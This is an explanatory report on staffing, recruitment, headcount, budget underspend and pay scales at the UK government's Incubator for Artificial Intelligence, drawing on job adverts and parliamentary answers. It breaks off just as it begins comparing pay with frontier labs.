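# Staffing, recruitment and pay at the UK Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI)

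## What is i.AI, and who has led it?

The Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI) is a small unit of the UK government that builds AI software for public services. Oliver Dowden, then deputy prime minister, launched it in November 2023. In July 2026 it had about 60 people, including engineers, designers, product managers and civil service strategists. Most of them came from outside the civil service, according to its *About us* page.

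Most of i.AI's tools do fairly routine office work. Consult analyses responses to government consultations. Extract turns old planning maps and documents into structured map data that councils can use. Government Digital & Data's *Director, Incubator for AI* (2025), a job advert from the government's digital profession, lists both among the unit's "major successes". A third tool, Parlex, lets officials search parliamentary debates to see who has said what about a policy.

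### Why ministers wanted engineers on the payroll

The unit was first called the *Incubator for Automation and Innovation*, which has the same initials. Dowden's modest plan for it became known as a "hit squad". Computer Weekly's *Deputy prime minister heads up AI central government drive* reported that he told the Financial Times he wanted 30 experts in AI and data engineering on a budget of about £5m a year. He thought AI was the nearest thing to a silver bullet for getting more out of public money. ITPro's *UK Government starts to recruit Incubator for AI team* covered his speech to a government training conference, in which he pointed to a trial of "AI red boxes". A red box is the case of papers that officials prepare for a minister, and Dowden suggested that AI could summarise and compile the papers instead.

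The hit squad was to be a small central team that would go into other people's services, find where AI might help most and build the tools itself. Its engineers would act as entrepreneurs in residence and advise departments on AI projects and purchases. On its first website, the unit promised much more, including a shared data infrastructure for all of government and training in programming and data science for thousands of civil servants. This was a lot for 30 people to deliver, and the tools i.AI went on to build are much narrower than those plans.

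The 2023 website justified employing these people on the grounds that government bodies were duplicating each other's AI work, that they lacked the infrastructure for it, and that some would never have the means to do it alone. Contractors could, in principle, have dealt with any of these problems. People who had worked at i.AI later made a fuller argument for employing staff. *How to build an AI team in government* (Wani, 2026) summarised a draft playbook on the unit, which Shahrukh Wani wrote with several others, including Alex Jones and Liam Wilkinson, two of i.AI's former or current leaders. Wani and colleagues argue that paying staff well costs less than using consultancies, and that what a team learns on one project stays in government for the next.

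Wani also roughly estimates that an engineer on £105,000 to £115,000 costs £163,000 to £178,000 a year. This includes an employer's pension contribution of 28.97%, plus 20% of the combined total for overheads. A consultant from one of the Big Four accounting firms, at £900 to £1,400 a day, costs £198,000 to £308,000 for 220 days. Dowden's budget of £5m for 30 people comes to about £167,000 a head, which is within the range for an engineer.

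The result depends heavily on those 220 days. If a consultant charges £900 a day, an employee is cheaper only if there is work for 180 to 200 days a year, while at £1,400 about 120 days is enough. A department with one short project should probably still hire the consultant. The calculation also leaves out recruitment costs, but it may overstate pension costs, because the employer pays no pension contribution on a technical allowance, the top-up that brings an engineer's pay closer to the market rate. For a unit with a steady queue of projects, which is what ministers wanted i.AI to be, employing staff is cheaper, though only slightly when compared with the cheapest consultants.

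### Moves between departments

i.AI started at the very centre of government. It belonged to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister and coordinates the others, and to the Prime Minister's Delivery Group. A staff biography in Imperial College London's *2025 fellows* gives its birthplace simply as Number 10.

After winning the July 2024 election, Labour decided to bring the government's digital teams together in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Cat Little, the Cabinet Office's permanent secretary (its most senior official), explained the timetable to MPs in the Public Accounts Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025). Oversight by ministers and officials had passed to DSIT on 1 September 2024. Budgets would follow on 1 April 2025, and staff and their line management on 1 June. For nine months, i.AI's engineers would therefore answer to DSIT's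 ministers while still employed by the Cabinet Office. Little thought these transfers were easier than moving the technical infrastructure, and compared the job to moving a start-up into a much bigger set of systems.

i.AI stopped being a separate organisation in January 2025, when DSIT merged it with the Central Digital and Data Office, the Geospatial Commission and the existing Government Digital Service (GDS). The merged organisation kept the GDS name, and a notice on the government's website, *Incubator for Artificial Intelligence*, describes it as the digital centre of government. Sarah Munby, then DSIT's permanent secretary, told the same hearing that the old digital teams had shared no boss in the Cabinet Office below the permanent secretary. The National Audit Office, which scrutinises public spending, had complained of confusion and a lack of accountability. Munby saw a real benefit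 in having one organisation to hold responsible, given how scarce AI expertise was. The merger also put i.AI's close link to Downing Street at risk, and Munby conceded that any reorganisation loses something.

The arrangement lasted about eighteen months. Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and broke up DSIT in one of his first moves. Under the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), a fact sheet of 22 July, GDS goes to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) and responsibility for AI adoption in the public sector goes to the Cabinet Office. i.AI fits both descriptions, because it is part of GDS and its whole purpose is AI adoption in the public sector.

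Neither the fact sheet nor *AI to power change at the heart of government*, a press release issued two days later, mentions i.AI by name. The press release announced an AI Taskforce under Patrick Vallance, the former chief scientific adviser, to lead AI adoption from the centre of government. Markson (2026) reported in *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup* that on 6 August Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, was still pressing ministers to say where each DSIT team was going.

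One small piece of evidence for the Cabinet Office is a vacancy for a lead applied AI engineer at i.AI. Government Digital & Data lists it with the tag "CO", the department's usual abbreviation, whereas the 2025 advert for the unit's director had the tag "GDS". But the vacancy has no date, and some other posts on the list still belong to DSIT, so the tag may be out of date. DCMS is the default answer based on the organisation chart from before the break-up, but the Cabinet Office, where i.AI started, makes more sense given the unit's work.

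Either way, the staff have had to change departments again. *Patrick Vallance put in charge of new UK AI taskforce*, in The Stack, quotes Angela Hilton, a former product lead at GDS, who pointed out that people there had belonged to three departments in three years. She wrote that each move takes time and money and "massively impacts delivery".

### How the civil service employs people

A civil servant's grade is their rank, and it sets their base salary, the part of pay on which the employer pays pension contributions. The grades that concern i.AI are, from the bottom, Senior Executive Officer (SEO), Grade 7, Grade 6 and the Senior Civil Service (SCS), where deputy directors are in band 1 and directors in band 2. An allowance is money on top of base salary, usually for a scarce skill. For example, Companies House, the register of companies, advertised for a lead software developer at SEO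 grade on a base of £41,571 to £45,784, plus a digital allowance of up to £11,000 that does not count towards the pension. A permanent post has no end date, while a fixed-term post ends on a date in the contract. The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 requires departments to choose new civil servants on merit, after a fair and open competition. In practice, a department publishes an advert with its criteria, and a panel ranks the candidates against them. A minister therefore cannot simply give a permanent job to an engineer they want to hire. The rule has exceptions for some temporary appointments and secondments. It governs entry to the civil service, so a department can move an existing official into a post without an open competition.

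### The directors and their deputies

Laura Gilbert was i.AI's first director. Until the end of 2024, she led both i.AI and 10DS, the data science team at 10 Downing Street, whose fellows made up much of i.AI's first technical staff. In November 2024, the minister Georgia Gould confirmed in a written parliamentary answer (Cabinet Office, *Prime Minister*, 2024) that i.AI would move to DSIT and that the prime minister's data science team would stay as it was.

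Accounts of Gilbert's next job differ. One says she left for the Ellison Institute of Technology, a research organisation in Oxford. According to a 2025 report in Computer Weekly, she left in January for the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation founded by the former prime minister, and was seconded back to government one day a week. The Science and Technology Committee's *Machinery of government changes* (2026) lists her as the Tony Blair Institute's Senior Director of AI when she gave evidence that September on the break-up of DSIT, so she was certainly there by then. She may have held posts at both organisations.

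It is unclear who ran i.AI in the months after she left. DSIT advertised for a permanent director on 14 August 2025, more than half a year later, with applications due by 1 September. The post was in band 2 of the Senior Civil Service, with a six-figure salary. The new director would act as the unit's chief executive, manage around 80 staff and report to GDS's Director General for Digital Centre Design. Government Digital & Data asked for deep knowledge of AI and a history of complex change in large organisations. Experience of leading AI start-ups or incubators was desirable but not essential. These criteria seem aimed more at a senior manager who understood the technology than at an engineer.

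The government does not seem to have announced who won the competition, or whether anyone did. The next director on record is Alex Jones, who held the job on an interim basis. Public Digital's *Former government AI leader joins PD as Senior Director* (2026) announced in August 2026 that Jones, one of the people behind the playbook's case against consultancies, had joined the firm, a consultancy that advises governments on technology. He had spent more than 20 years on digital and data work in the UK government and in international development. He had been executive director for insights, research and AI at Ofsted, the schools inspectorate, and before that had worked on emerging technology at the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office. Earlier still he was head of evidence and transformation at Number 10, where, by Public Digital's account, he founded 10DS. The last known director of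 i.AI before him had also run 10DS. Although i.AI recruits mostly from outside, its known directors have come from a small group of insiders.

Jones's title of interim director is the best evidence of what happened in 2025. If he still held it when he left for Public Digital, the post had no permanent holder nearly a year after applications closed, so either the panel appointed nobody or the person it chose did not stay. But the dates of his time at i.AI are not public, and he could have filled the gap in 2025 until a permanent director arrived. No successor to him appears in the public record, so it is unclear who the present director is, or whether there is one.

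By the start of 2026, the government had hired Kalbir Sohi as its first chief AI officer, to oversee the AI teams at GDS, as Global Government Forum reported in *UK government appoints first chief AI officer* (2026). Sohi had been product director for core infrastructure at Spotify, and before that had founded a start-up and held senior roles at HM Revenue & Customs, Facebook and the software firm Weaveworks. On paper, the chief AI officer's remit includes i.AI. It is less clear how Sohi and i.AI's director divided the work, since the director reported to a director general according to the 2025 job advert.

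Two other people have spoken publicly for the unit. Liam Wilkinson was its head of AI Incubation in November 2025, when he presented Parlex, Extract and a library of reusable code and prompts to Californian state officials. In the California Department of Technology's *The United Kingdom is Building AI for the Public Good* (2026), he said the government had set up i.AI to hire strong technical people directly and give them room to experiment in organisations that normally avoid risk. He invited the Californians to "steal our code with pride". His career before i.AI is unclear from public accounts.

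Pippa Fernandes works on the policy side as Deputy Director for Strategy and Impact, according to SXSW London's speaker biography, *Pippa Fernandes*. The biography also describes i.AI's work with the Department for Education on AI tutoring tools for up to 450,000 children on free school meals. Fernandes previously led on wider AI strategy and held several government roles, including one at Number 10 on people neither in work nor looking for it. Fernandes appears to have taken over from Victoria Bew, who held a similar post, Deputy Director for Strategy, in 2025.

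## How did i.AI recruit, and how many posts did it fill?

Most of i.AI's founding technical team were 10DS fellows, according to Eoin Mulgrew (2026), who runs the fellowship programme there. In *Rewiring the State*, a talk to AI engineers, he called the unit "essentially a spin-out" of the programme. Other records fit his account. The National Audit Office (2024) wrote in *Use of artificial intelligence in government* that i.AI reported to the director of 10DS. Bew (2024), in *Welcome to the i.AI*, traced the unit's first open-source tool, Redbox, to a hackathon that 10DS hosted.

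10DS chooses fellows through its own selection process, which is open only to people from outside government and concentrates on technical skill. The process is hard, and Mulgrew says it accepts about 0.7% to 0.8% of applicants. He thinks the standard civil service process does many things well but is not good at finding exceptional engineers. He gave the acceptance rate in a talk where he was also recruiting, so he had a reason to make the programme sound exclusive, and the rate describes the fellowship in 2026, not the people who started i.AI in 2023. Still, the programme has supplied staff to several government AI teams. One early fellow, Harry Coppock, went to the AI Safety Institute and led work on Inspect, its tool for testing AI agents. Another, Dan James, founded the Justice AI team at the Ministry of Justice.

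The fellowship let i.AI start quickly because government had already found and tested the fellows, but it was much less useful for growth. In February 2024, Dowden announced 40 more posts for people who would spread the first tools across government. The fellowship accepts fewer than 1 in 100 applicants and also supplies other teams, so it could hardly fill these posts as well, and i.AI had to advertise.

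### Two ways to hire an engineer

The Incubator for AI's *Senior Frontend Developer (i.AI)* (2024) advertised a permanent Grade 7 post through a fairly ordinary civil service competition. The advert ran from 28 October to 3 November. Applicants had to send a CV and a personal statement of up to 750 words showing how they met nine essential skills, which left about 80 words for each skill. If many people applied, i.AI could make the first cut on the statement alone.

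Candidates who got through did a 90-minute pair coding exercise, where they shared their screen, wrote code for a set task and answered technical questions. A panel then interviewed them about their experience and technical knowledge. It also scored them on three "behaviours", which are standard headings for how someone acts at work: *Seeing the Big Picture*, *Working Together* and *Delivering at Pace*. i.AI suggested that candidates prepare examples in the STAR format, describing a situation, the task they faced, the action they took and the result. The Government Recruitment Service, which runs recruitment for many departments, handled pre-employment checks and requests for adjustments.

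This process included a 90-minute coding test, so Mulgrew's complaint about standard recruitment only partly applies to it. The problem is probably in the stages before and after the test. A good engineer from a start-up may never have written a statement against a list of criteria or given an example in STAR format, while many weaker candidates with public sector experience have practised both for years. i.AI seems to have recognised this, because it offered applicants an information session the day after the advert opened.

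By 2026, i.AI was advertising engineering jobs on a jobs board of its own. The Incubator for AI's *Applied AI Engineer* covers every level of experience in a single advert, which stays open until i.AI has filled all the posts. An applicant sends a CV and then goes through some or all of five stages:

1. a short conversation
2. a technical test to do at home
3. an interview in which i.AI goes through the test with the candidate
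4. an interview with a wider group from the team
5. a final interview with senior staff.

i.AI then sponsors the candidate's security clearance. The process no longer includes the 750-word statement or the named behaviours. An engineer who is good at the job but knows nothing about the civil service should find it much easier to understand. It also resembles how a technology company hires. The third stage matters more than it would have a few years ago, because AI models can now do many take-home coding tests, and discussing the code is a simple way to find out whether the candidate understands it.

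The 2026 process has up to five stages after the application, compared with two in 2024. If it is faster, the time saved must come from rolling recruitment, which lets i.AI interview a good candidate at once instead of waiting for a closing date and then sifting a whole batch. i.AI has not published its average time to hire for either process, so we can't check this directly.

i.AI also changed the terms. The 2024 post was permanent, while the 2026 engineering posts last 24 months. An appointment that short might suggest that i.AI was using one of the exceptions to open competition, but it still advertises the jobs publicly and lists every element of the selection process, citing the rules of the Civil Service Commission, the regulator of civil service recruitment. It appears to have redesigned the competition within those rules.

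The October 2024 page also lists, next to the frontend job, a permanent post for a lead applied AI engineer at i.AI, tagged "CO". The similar listing that seemed a possible sign of a return to the Cabinet Office in 2026 is therefore probably left over from 2024, when the Cabinet Office still employed i.AI's staff. It is no real evidence of where the unit went after the break-up of DSIT.

### Recruiters of its own

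In 2026, i.AI also set out to build an in-house headhunting team. It advertised for this "Founding Sourcing Team" in *Sourcing Partner*. Members would get to know people in start-ups, frontier labs and "hacker houses" (shared homes where programmers live and work), keep in touch with them and run events. In one interview stage, candidates identify talented people and suggest events worth attending. The team would search for senior civil servants as well as engineers.

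A second post, *Senior Talent Partner, i.AI*, closed to applications on 19 July 2026. Its holder would run each recruitment competition from the first talk with the hiring manager to the new recruit's first day. i.AI said in the advert that speed and how it treats candidates can decide whether it hires someone or loses them to a frontier lab or a well-funded start-up. For the sourcing job, it aimed to tell candidates the outcome of each stage within a week. The 2024 frontend advert still listed the sift and interview dates as "TBC".

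i.AI used something closer to the old process for its own recruiters. It asked applicants for the sourcing partner posts to write a 500-word statement and scored them on four civil service behaviours, so the lighter process seems to be mainly for engineers. It is not public whether i.AI filled either post. A headhunter in government can only persuade an engineer to apply, because the engineer must still win the competition.

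The playbook that the International Growth Centre, an economics research organisation, put online in September 2026 treats recruitment as one part of a larger job. In Wani's summary, a government should pay technical staff well, give them a strong purpose and freedom to act, set them hard but achievable tasks, and reduce the red tape they face. It should also create technical career ladders, so that engineers can gain seniority without becoming managers. Wani and colleagues also want projects that matter to political leaders and are difficult enough to interest good engineers.

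This advice is sensible and comes partly from insiders, and the 2026 engineering advert reflects some of it by listing four levels for engineers. But the 24-month contracts fit poorly with the rest. A career ladder is less useful to someone whose job ends in two years, and the playbook's case against consultancies depends on staff carrying what they learn from one project to the next. i.AI does invite applicants to ask about the contract length, so extensions may be common. Mulgrew also says that the outsiders 10DS brings in tend not to leave government. A fixed term may not be a drawback for an engineer who only meant to spend two years in public service.

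### Headcount against target

i.AI began with 30 technical posts, and the 40 that Dowden added took its target to 70. In September 2024, Feryal Clark, the minister for AI and digital government, told Parliament in a written answer, *Incubator for Artificial Intelligence*, that it had the equivalent of 43 full-time staff. Trendall (2024), in *Incubator for AI grows to 40-plus staff*, presented this as growth, which it was, though it was also only 61% of the target. The next count comes from a Financial Times report of September 2025. Fudzilla's *UK’s AI ‘hit squad’ can’t hire enough staff* (2025), a summary of that report on a technology news site, gives 46 employees at the beginning of June.

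| Date | Staff in post | Target or plan | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 30 at first | 30 | Bew |
| February 2024 | no figure | 70 | Bew |
| September 2024 | 43 (full-time equivalent) | 70 | *Incubator for Artificial Intelligence* |
| June 2025 | 46 | 70 | Fudzilla |
| August 2025 | no figure | around 80 | advert for i.AI's director |
| July 2026 | about 60 | no figure | Incubator for Artificial Intelligence |

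In the nine months to June 2025, i.AI therefore grew by about three people. The true increase may be smaller, because the 2024 figure counts full-time equivalents and the 2025 figure seems to count employees, some of whom may work part-time. Over the following thirteen months it added about 14 people, but it was still ten short of a target that was by then more than two years old. Wani's figure of "60-ish people" in September 2026 suggests that it had not grown much over the summer.

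The figure of around 80 is the closest thing to a new target, but it may have included contractors or people on secondment, and ministers do not appear to have announced it as a goal.

i.AI's original 30 staff were technical experts, whereas the 60 people there in 2026 include operations staff and strategists. The number of engineers has therefore probably not doubled, although total staff numbers have about doubled.

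### The 2024-25 underspend

i.AI spent £5m of its £12m budget for the year to 31 March 2025, including £3.7m on staff, according to Fudzilla's summary of the Financial Times report. In reply to a freedom of information request, DSIT attributed the underspend mainly to "delays in recruitment".

That can't be the whole explanation, at least if it refers only to salaries. With about 45 people in post, £3.7m comes to roughly £82,000 each. Another 25 people at the same cost would have added about £2.1m, less than a third of the £7m that i.AI did not spend. Even if all 25 had been engineers at £178,000 a year, the top of Wani's estimate including pension and overheads, they would have added only about £4.5m.

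The rest of the money must have been for other things. The National Audit Office recorded i.AI's estimate that it would need £101m over the five years to 2028-29, before inflation, for a staff of about 70. That averages £20m a year, or almost £290,000 for each member of staff, which is far more than a well-paid engineer costs. At the time, i.AI still planned to build shared infrastructure for other departments. Slow hiring could have held back this spending too, because a unit with too few engineers would build less and buy less computing power. But some of the gap may have arisen because those early plans were narrowed. There is no public breakdown of the £12m that would show how much each factor contributed.

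When the story came out, DSIT took a quite different tone, telling reporters, "We don't recognise these claims about hiring issues", and explaining that recruitment can take time when a team wants the very best people. This is just about compatible with its earlier freedom of information reply, if DSIT meant that hiring was slow but that good people wanted the jobs. The earlier reply deserves more weight because DSIT was explaining its own accounts rather than responding to bad press.

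### Why the posts stayed empty

The best-documented cause is a long pause in hiring during 2024. On 10 October, in a second written answer titled *Incubator for Artificial Intelligence*, Clark told Parliament that i.AI had paused recruitment for the pre-election period, the weeks before a general election when the civil service avoids new commitments, and would resume "shortly". The election had been on 4 July, more than three months earlier. The pause lasted about five months if it began with the campaign in late May and ended with the frontend advert of 28 October. The whole pause fell in a financial year when i.AI was supposed to grow by more than half.

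The pause would have delayed hiring even after it ended, because someone who applied in early November still had to pass the coding exercise and the panel, get security clearance and serve a notice period, and might not have started until the spring. These delays account for much of the underspend and some of the weak growth up to June 2025.

The change of department may explain why i.AI waited until October, which the election campaign does not. The new government announced the unit's move to DSIT in July, just after the election, but the Cabinet Office went on employing its staff, and somebody had to decide who would approve and pay for new posts. i.AI told applicants for the frontend job that they would join the Cabinet Office and then move to DSIT, probably in April 2025. That could have put some people off, but Clark did not mention the reorganisation as a reason for the delay, and the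 only evidence that it was one is the timing.

Slow procedure is also a likely cause. The best evidence is that i.AI later dropped the written statement for engineers, opened rolling recruitment and advertised for recruiters who could move fast enough to compete with the labs, changes its managers were unlikely to make if the old process had been working. Growth picked up over roughly the same period, but the new process can't account for all of it, because i.AI was also filling posts left vacant in 2024 and had no general election to disrupt hiring.

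It is harder to judge whether i.AI was short of good applicants. The Financial Times, citing a person familiar with the matter, reported that recent posts had attracted nearly 250 applications, but the number of posts and the quality of the applicants are unknown. At the 10DS fellowship's acceptance rate, 250 applications would produce about two hires, so i.AI could have had many applications and still struggled to find people it wanted. In the National Audit Office's survey of 87 government bodies in autumn 2023, 70% said difficulty in recruiting or keeping staff with AI skills was a barrier to using AI. It would be surprising if i.AI had avoided this problem completely, though it offered better pay and more interesting work than most of those bodies.

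i.AI probably lost some candidates because of vetting, though nobody has published how many. Its engineers need security check (SC) clearance, which allows regular access to secret material. In 2024, i.AI told applicants that they would normally need to have lived in the UK for all of the past five years, and that anyone who hadn't might face a longer wait or be unable to take the job. By 2026 it was asking engineers for only two years of UK residence in the past five.

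i.AI may have hired more people than the growth in its headcount, because some staff left, including for frontier labs. A rise from 43 to 46, for example, could mean that fifteen people joined and twelve left. i.AI has not published how many people joined and left each year.

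## What does i.AI pay, and how is the premium built?

In 2026, i.AI offered between £85,000 and £145,000 to its applied AI engineers, who build products around the latest AI models. Its other software engineers could earn about £105,000 at most, and its recruiters about half that. The applied AI engineers' base salaries are ordinary for the civil service, but they also receive an unusual technical allowance, which is larger than the base salary for the most senior of them.

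### How the allowance works

An engineer who joins from outside the civil service normally starts on the lowest base salary for the grade, according to *Lead Applied AI Engineer (i.AI)*, an i.AI job advert from autumn 2024. Any pay above that minimum is a non-pensionable allowance.

The government normally sets these allowances through the DDaT pay framework. Civil Service World reported in 2024 that the framework was about four years old and let departments pay up to £10,000 a year more than usual. The government approved an updated version for all departments in March 2025, according to the Government Digital Service.

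A department has to make a business case before it can use the framework. The Cabinet Office's *Civil Service Pay Remit Guidance 2026 to 2027* (2026) then lets it pay allowances for hard-to-fill jobs on a standard list of digital, data and cyber roles. Departments usually fund these by spending less on contractors and temporary staff. Unlike other new allowances, these don't count towards the 3.5% limit on how much a department's pay bill can rise in the year, which gives departments a good reason to stay within the framework.

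The size of the allowance depends on the job, the grade and an assessment of the person's skills. The Home Office's *Pay Framework Allowance (PFA)* explains how one department sets it. A recruit accepts a provisional job offer, then has ten working days to rate themselves on six skills from the advert and give evidence. The Home Office takes up to ten more working days to decide. At Grade 7 outside London, base salary starts at £62,732 and total pay can reach £80,400, so the allowance can be up to £17,668. The Home Office reviews the allowance every year and can reduce or withdraw it at any time.

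This is a strange way to recruit someone from a technology company, because they would have to accept the job before knowing the salary. i.AI assesses skills at interview instead, so it should be able to offer a definite figure.

### What i.AI offered in 2024-25

Before 2026, i.AI paid AI engineers and other specialists on a similar kind of pay scale. The first two rows below come from the Incubator for AI, and the others come from the Government Recruitment Service's *AI Evaluation Engineer (i.AI)* (2025) and *Senior Delivery Manager (i.AI)* (2024).

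| Post | Grade | Full range | London range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead applied AI engineer | 6 | £67,126–£103,924 | not listed |
| Senior frontend developer | 7 | £55,403–£89,880 | £61,005–£89,880 |
| AI evaluation engineer | probably 7 | £55,403–£70,219 | £61,005–£70,219 |
| Senior delivery manager | probably 7 | £55,403–£70,219 | £61,005–£70,219 |

In London, a frontend developer could get an allowance of up to £28,875. An AI evaluation engineer, who would test models for accuracy and bias, could get only up to £9,214, the same as a delivery manager. This is probably because the allowance depended on the job title, and i.AI had matched the evaluation post to a role with a lower maximum.

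The top of the lead engineer's pay range was competitive within government. In February 2025, the Department for Work and Pensions was offering up to £89,995, about £14,000 less, for a lead DevOps engineer (who builds and runs the systems that software depends on) at the same grade. But i.AI's advertised range was almost £37,000 wide, so someone deciding whether to leave a private company for i.AI would have had little idea what it might offer them.

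### The 2026 scale

i.AI has since replaced that range with four levels for applied AI engineers. The Incubator for AI now publishes the base and allowance separately. The last column below applies the employer's pension rate of 28.97% to the base.

| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total pay | Employer pension contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | £44,195 | £40,805–£50,805 | £85,000–£95,000 | about £12,800 |
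| 5 | £58,040 | £46,960–£56,960 | £105,000–£115,000 | about £16,800 |
| 6 | £71,525 | £53,475–£63,475 | £125,000–£135,000 | about £20,700 |
| 7 | £71,525 | £73,475 | £145,000 | about £20,700 |

The latest advert on record, from September 2026, is for a principal applied AI engineer. Rodeo's *AI Engineer*, a copy of the advert on a jobs site, lists the same £71,525 base and £73,475 allowance as Level 7, so the top of the scale had not changed by then.

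i.AI does not say whether this scale is part of the DDaT pay framework, but it almost certainly isn't. The best evidence is the size of the allowances. In *Lead Full Stack Engineer*, an advert from July 2026 for someone to lead work on both the visible and the underlying parts of a product, i.AI calls the job a "GDAD role", short for Government Digital and Data. The allowance for that job is at most £22,600. The smallest allowance for an applied AI engineer is £40,805, and this is at a level whose base salary is far lower.

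Pay at the AI Security Institute (AISI) also suggests that i.AI's scale is outside the framework. AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, is the government body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities. Its scale for engineers has the same kind of levels as i.AI's, and the same totals at Levels 4 and 5. AISI says its scale is outside the framework because the work needs deep expertise in frontier AI safety and advanced AI architectures.

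i.AI's applied AI adverts also lack the "GDAD" label, but this is weaker evidence, because some of its other adverts with much smaller allowances lack it too.

How i.AI got permission for the higher scale is not public. The Cabinet Office allows departments to ask for extra money to fix recruitment problems in a particular profession. They must show that the problems are exceptional and severely threaten a service, and that low pay is a cause. Senior officials can approve some requests affecting fewer than 500 staff without going to a minister. i.AI has few enough staff to meet that limit, but its scale may have come from an earlier agreement, perhaps the one that covers AISI.

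Leaving the framework appears to have let i.AI raise AI engineers' pay so much. A Level 6 engineer starts on £125,000, about £21,000 above the most that i.AI offered a lead applied AI engineer in early 2025. The levels may not match the old grades exactly, but the base at Level 6 is close to a Grade 6 salary. Pay for other software engineers has barely changed. In August 2026, i.AI offered up to £88,670 for a Grade 7 post in *Senior Full Stack Engineer*, compared with up to £89,880 for a frontend developer at the same grade in October 2024.

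### What the allowance does to a pension

An engineer at the bottom of Level 5 earns £105,000, made up of a £58,040 base and a £46,960 allowance. The employer contributes 28.97% of the base to the engineer's pension, or about £16,800. If the whole salary counted towards the pension, the contribution would be about £30,400.

The government therefore saves about £13,600 a year on this engineer. The civil service pension is a defined benefit scheme, so retirement income depends on pensionable pay and length of membership. The engineer earns a pension as if their salary were £58,040. This may matter little to someone who expects to stay for two years, but it makes the job less valuable in the long term than the headline salary suggests.

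It also somewhat strengthens the case for employing staff instead of consultants. Wani estimated that a Level 5 engineer costs £163,000 to £178,000 a year, but he applied the pension rate to the whole salary. Applying it only to the base, and keeping his 20% for overheads, gives about £146,000 to £158,000. An engineer would then become cheaper than a £900-a-day consultant once there was work for about 162 to 176 days a year, rather than 180 to 200.

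Pensions also narrow some of the pay gaps between jobs at i.AI. *Principal Technologist*, a July 2026 advert for a senior technical post on a government phone service, offers a starting salary of £74,605 and an employer pension contribution of £21,613, or about £96,200 in total. A Level 4 engineer starts on £85,000, over £10,000 more, but the total with pension is about £97,800, only about £1,600 more. A candidate who values the pension might see little difference between the two offers.

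Under this system, a rise in base pay can increase pension contributions without increasing cash pay. The Level 4 base of £44,195 is lower than i.AI's July 2026 starting salary of £47,355 for a Senior Executive Officer in London, so it probably dates from before the latest civil service pay award. AISI already uses £47,355 as its Level 4 base, but its total is still £85,000 to £95,000 because its allowance is correspondingly smaller. If i.AI makes the same change, its Level 4 engineers will get about £900 a year more in pension contributions and no extra cash.

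### Who gets the premium

i.AI's higher scale also covers the person who runs the applied AI team. In *Head of Applied AI Engineering*, an advert from May 2026, i.AI offered £105,000 to £145,000 and expected the successful candidate to spend more than half their time on hands-on technical work. Engineers in other teams, including managers, get much less. *Principal Full Stack Engineer (Engineering Manager)*, from August 2026, has a maximum of £105,460, and *Lead Cloud Platform Engineer, AI Platform*, from July, has a maximum of £90,756.

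i.AI's recruiters get no technical allowance. The Incubator for AI offered its senior talent partner £47,355 to £52,090. Pay for the sourcing partners, who would do the headhunting, was £40,415 to £48,620 in the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Incubator for AI (i.AI)*.

| Post advertised in 2026 | Total pay | Technical allowance |
|---|---|---|
| Applied AI engineer | £85,000–£145,000 | £40,805–£73,475 |
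| Head of applied AI engineering | £105,000–£145,000 | £46,960–£73,475 |
| Principal full stack engineer (manager) | £77,425–£105,460 | £7,750–£22,600 |
| Lead full stack engineer | £69,675–£105,460 | up to £22,600 |
| Lead cloud platform engineer | £69,675–£90,756 | up to £16,151 |
| Senior full stack engineer | £64,450–£88,670 | £7,600–£20,100 |
| Senior talent partner | £47,355–£52,090 | none listed |
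| Sourcing partner | £40,415–£48,620 | none listed |

The pay gap between applied AI engineers and full stack engineers is hard to justify from the work alone. Both work in the same small product teams, and full stack engineers also connect AI models to the finished software. i.AI lets candidates for the £145,000 principal post offer full stack engineering as their main expertise, if they are also strong in machine learning and entrepreneurship. The better argument for the gap is that people with AI experience have better offers elsewhere. But a full stack engineer who knows some machine learning would be wise to apply for the applied AI job, and full stack engineers already at i.AI might resent being paid up to £40,000 less than a colleague at a similar level.

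The director's salary shows how far i.AI has moved from the usual civil service hierarchy, in which pay normally rises with the number of people someone manages and the decisions they answer for. In 2025, DSIT offered up to £130,000 for a director to lead about 80 people, in an advert that Global Resourcing Solutions posted on a jobs site. That is £15,000 less than a Level 7 engineer gets and less than the top of Level 6. The director's total package may still be slightly better. If the whole £130,000 were pensionable at the same rate, salary and employer contribution would come to about £167,700, compared with £165,700 for the engineer.

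### Comparison with the rest of government

AISI is i.AI's closest competitor within government. Most of AISI's offers to technical staff are between £65,000 and £145,000, while most of i.AI's offers to applied AI engineers are between £85,000 and £145,000. AISI's range starts lower because it also hires at Level 3, for £65,000 to £75,000, while i.AI's scale starts at Level 4. The difference therefore does not mean that i.AI pays more for the same engineer.

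i.AI probably took its scale from AISI. AISI was already offering the Level 3 range in 2025, according to IT Jobs Watch's *Software Engineer*, a copy of one of its adverts, and i.AI was still using the old grades in February that year. Starting at Level 4 also makes more sense if someone else designed the scale. Sharing it has an advantage for the government, since its two best-known AI teams can't easily bid against each other for the same person. An engineer choosing between them would have to decide mostly on the work.

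According to Fudzilla's summary of the Financial Times report, i.AI paid an average of £67,300 across all its jobs in 2024-25, while the civil service median was £35,680. This almost twofold gap isn't a fair measure of the premium, partly because a few high salaries can raise an average much more than a median, but mainly because the civil service employs many people in junior grades and i.AI employs very few. The average was only about 10% above what a new Grade 7 recruit would get without an allowance, since the lowest salary for that grade in i.AI's London adverts that year was £61,005.

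i.AI spent £3.7m that year, enough to pay 55 people the average of £67,300, but it had fewer than 50. The £3.7m therefore probably includes pension contributions and employer's national insurance as well as salaries. i.AI does not appear to have published an average for any later year, but the new scale should have raised it.

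## Can government compete with frontier labs for technical staff?

Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, have been hiring in London, where i.AI also recruits engineers, and they pay far more. i.AI's most senior engineers earn £145,000, less than the lowest salary in any of the 2026 adverts from Anthropic and OpenAI listed below.

### What the labs pay in London

The labs pay most to people who train models. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Science of Scaling* and *Research Engineer, Pretraining Scaling (London)* and OpenAI's *Researcher, Training* are adverts for this kind of work. i.AI builds products around other companies' models, so it doesn't need most of these people.

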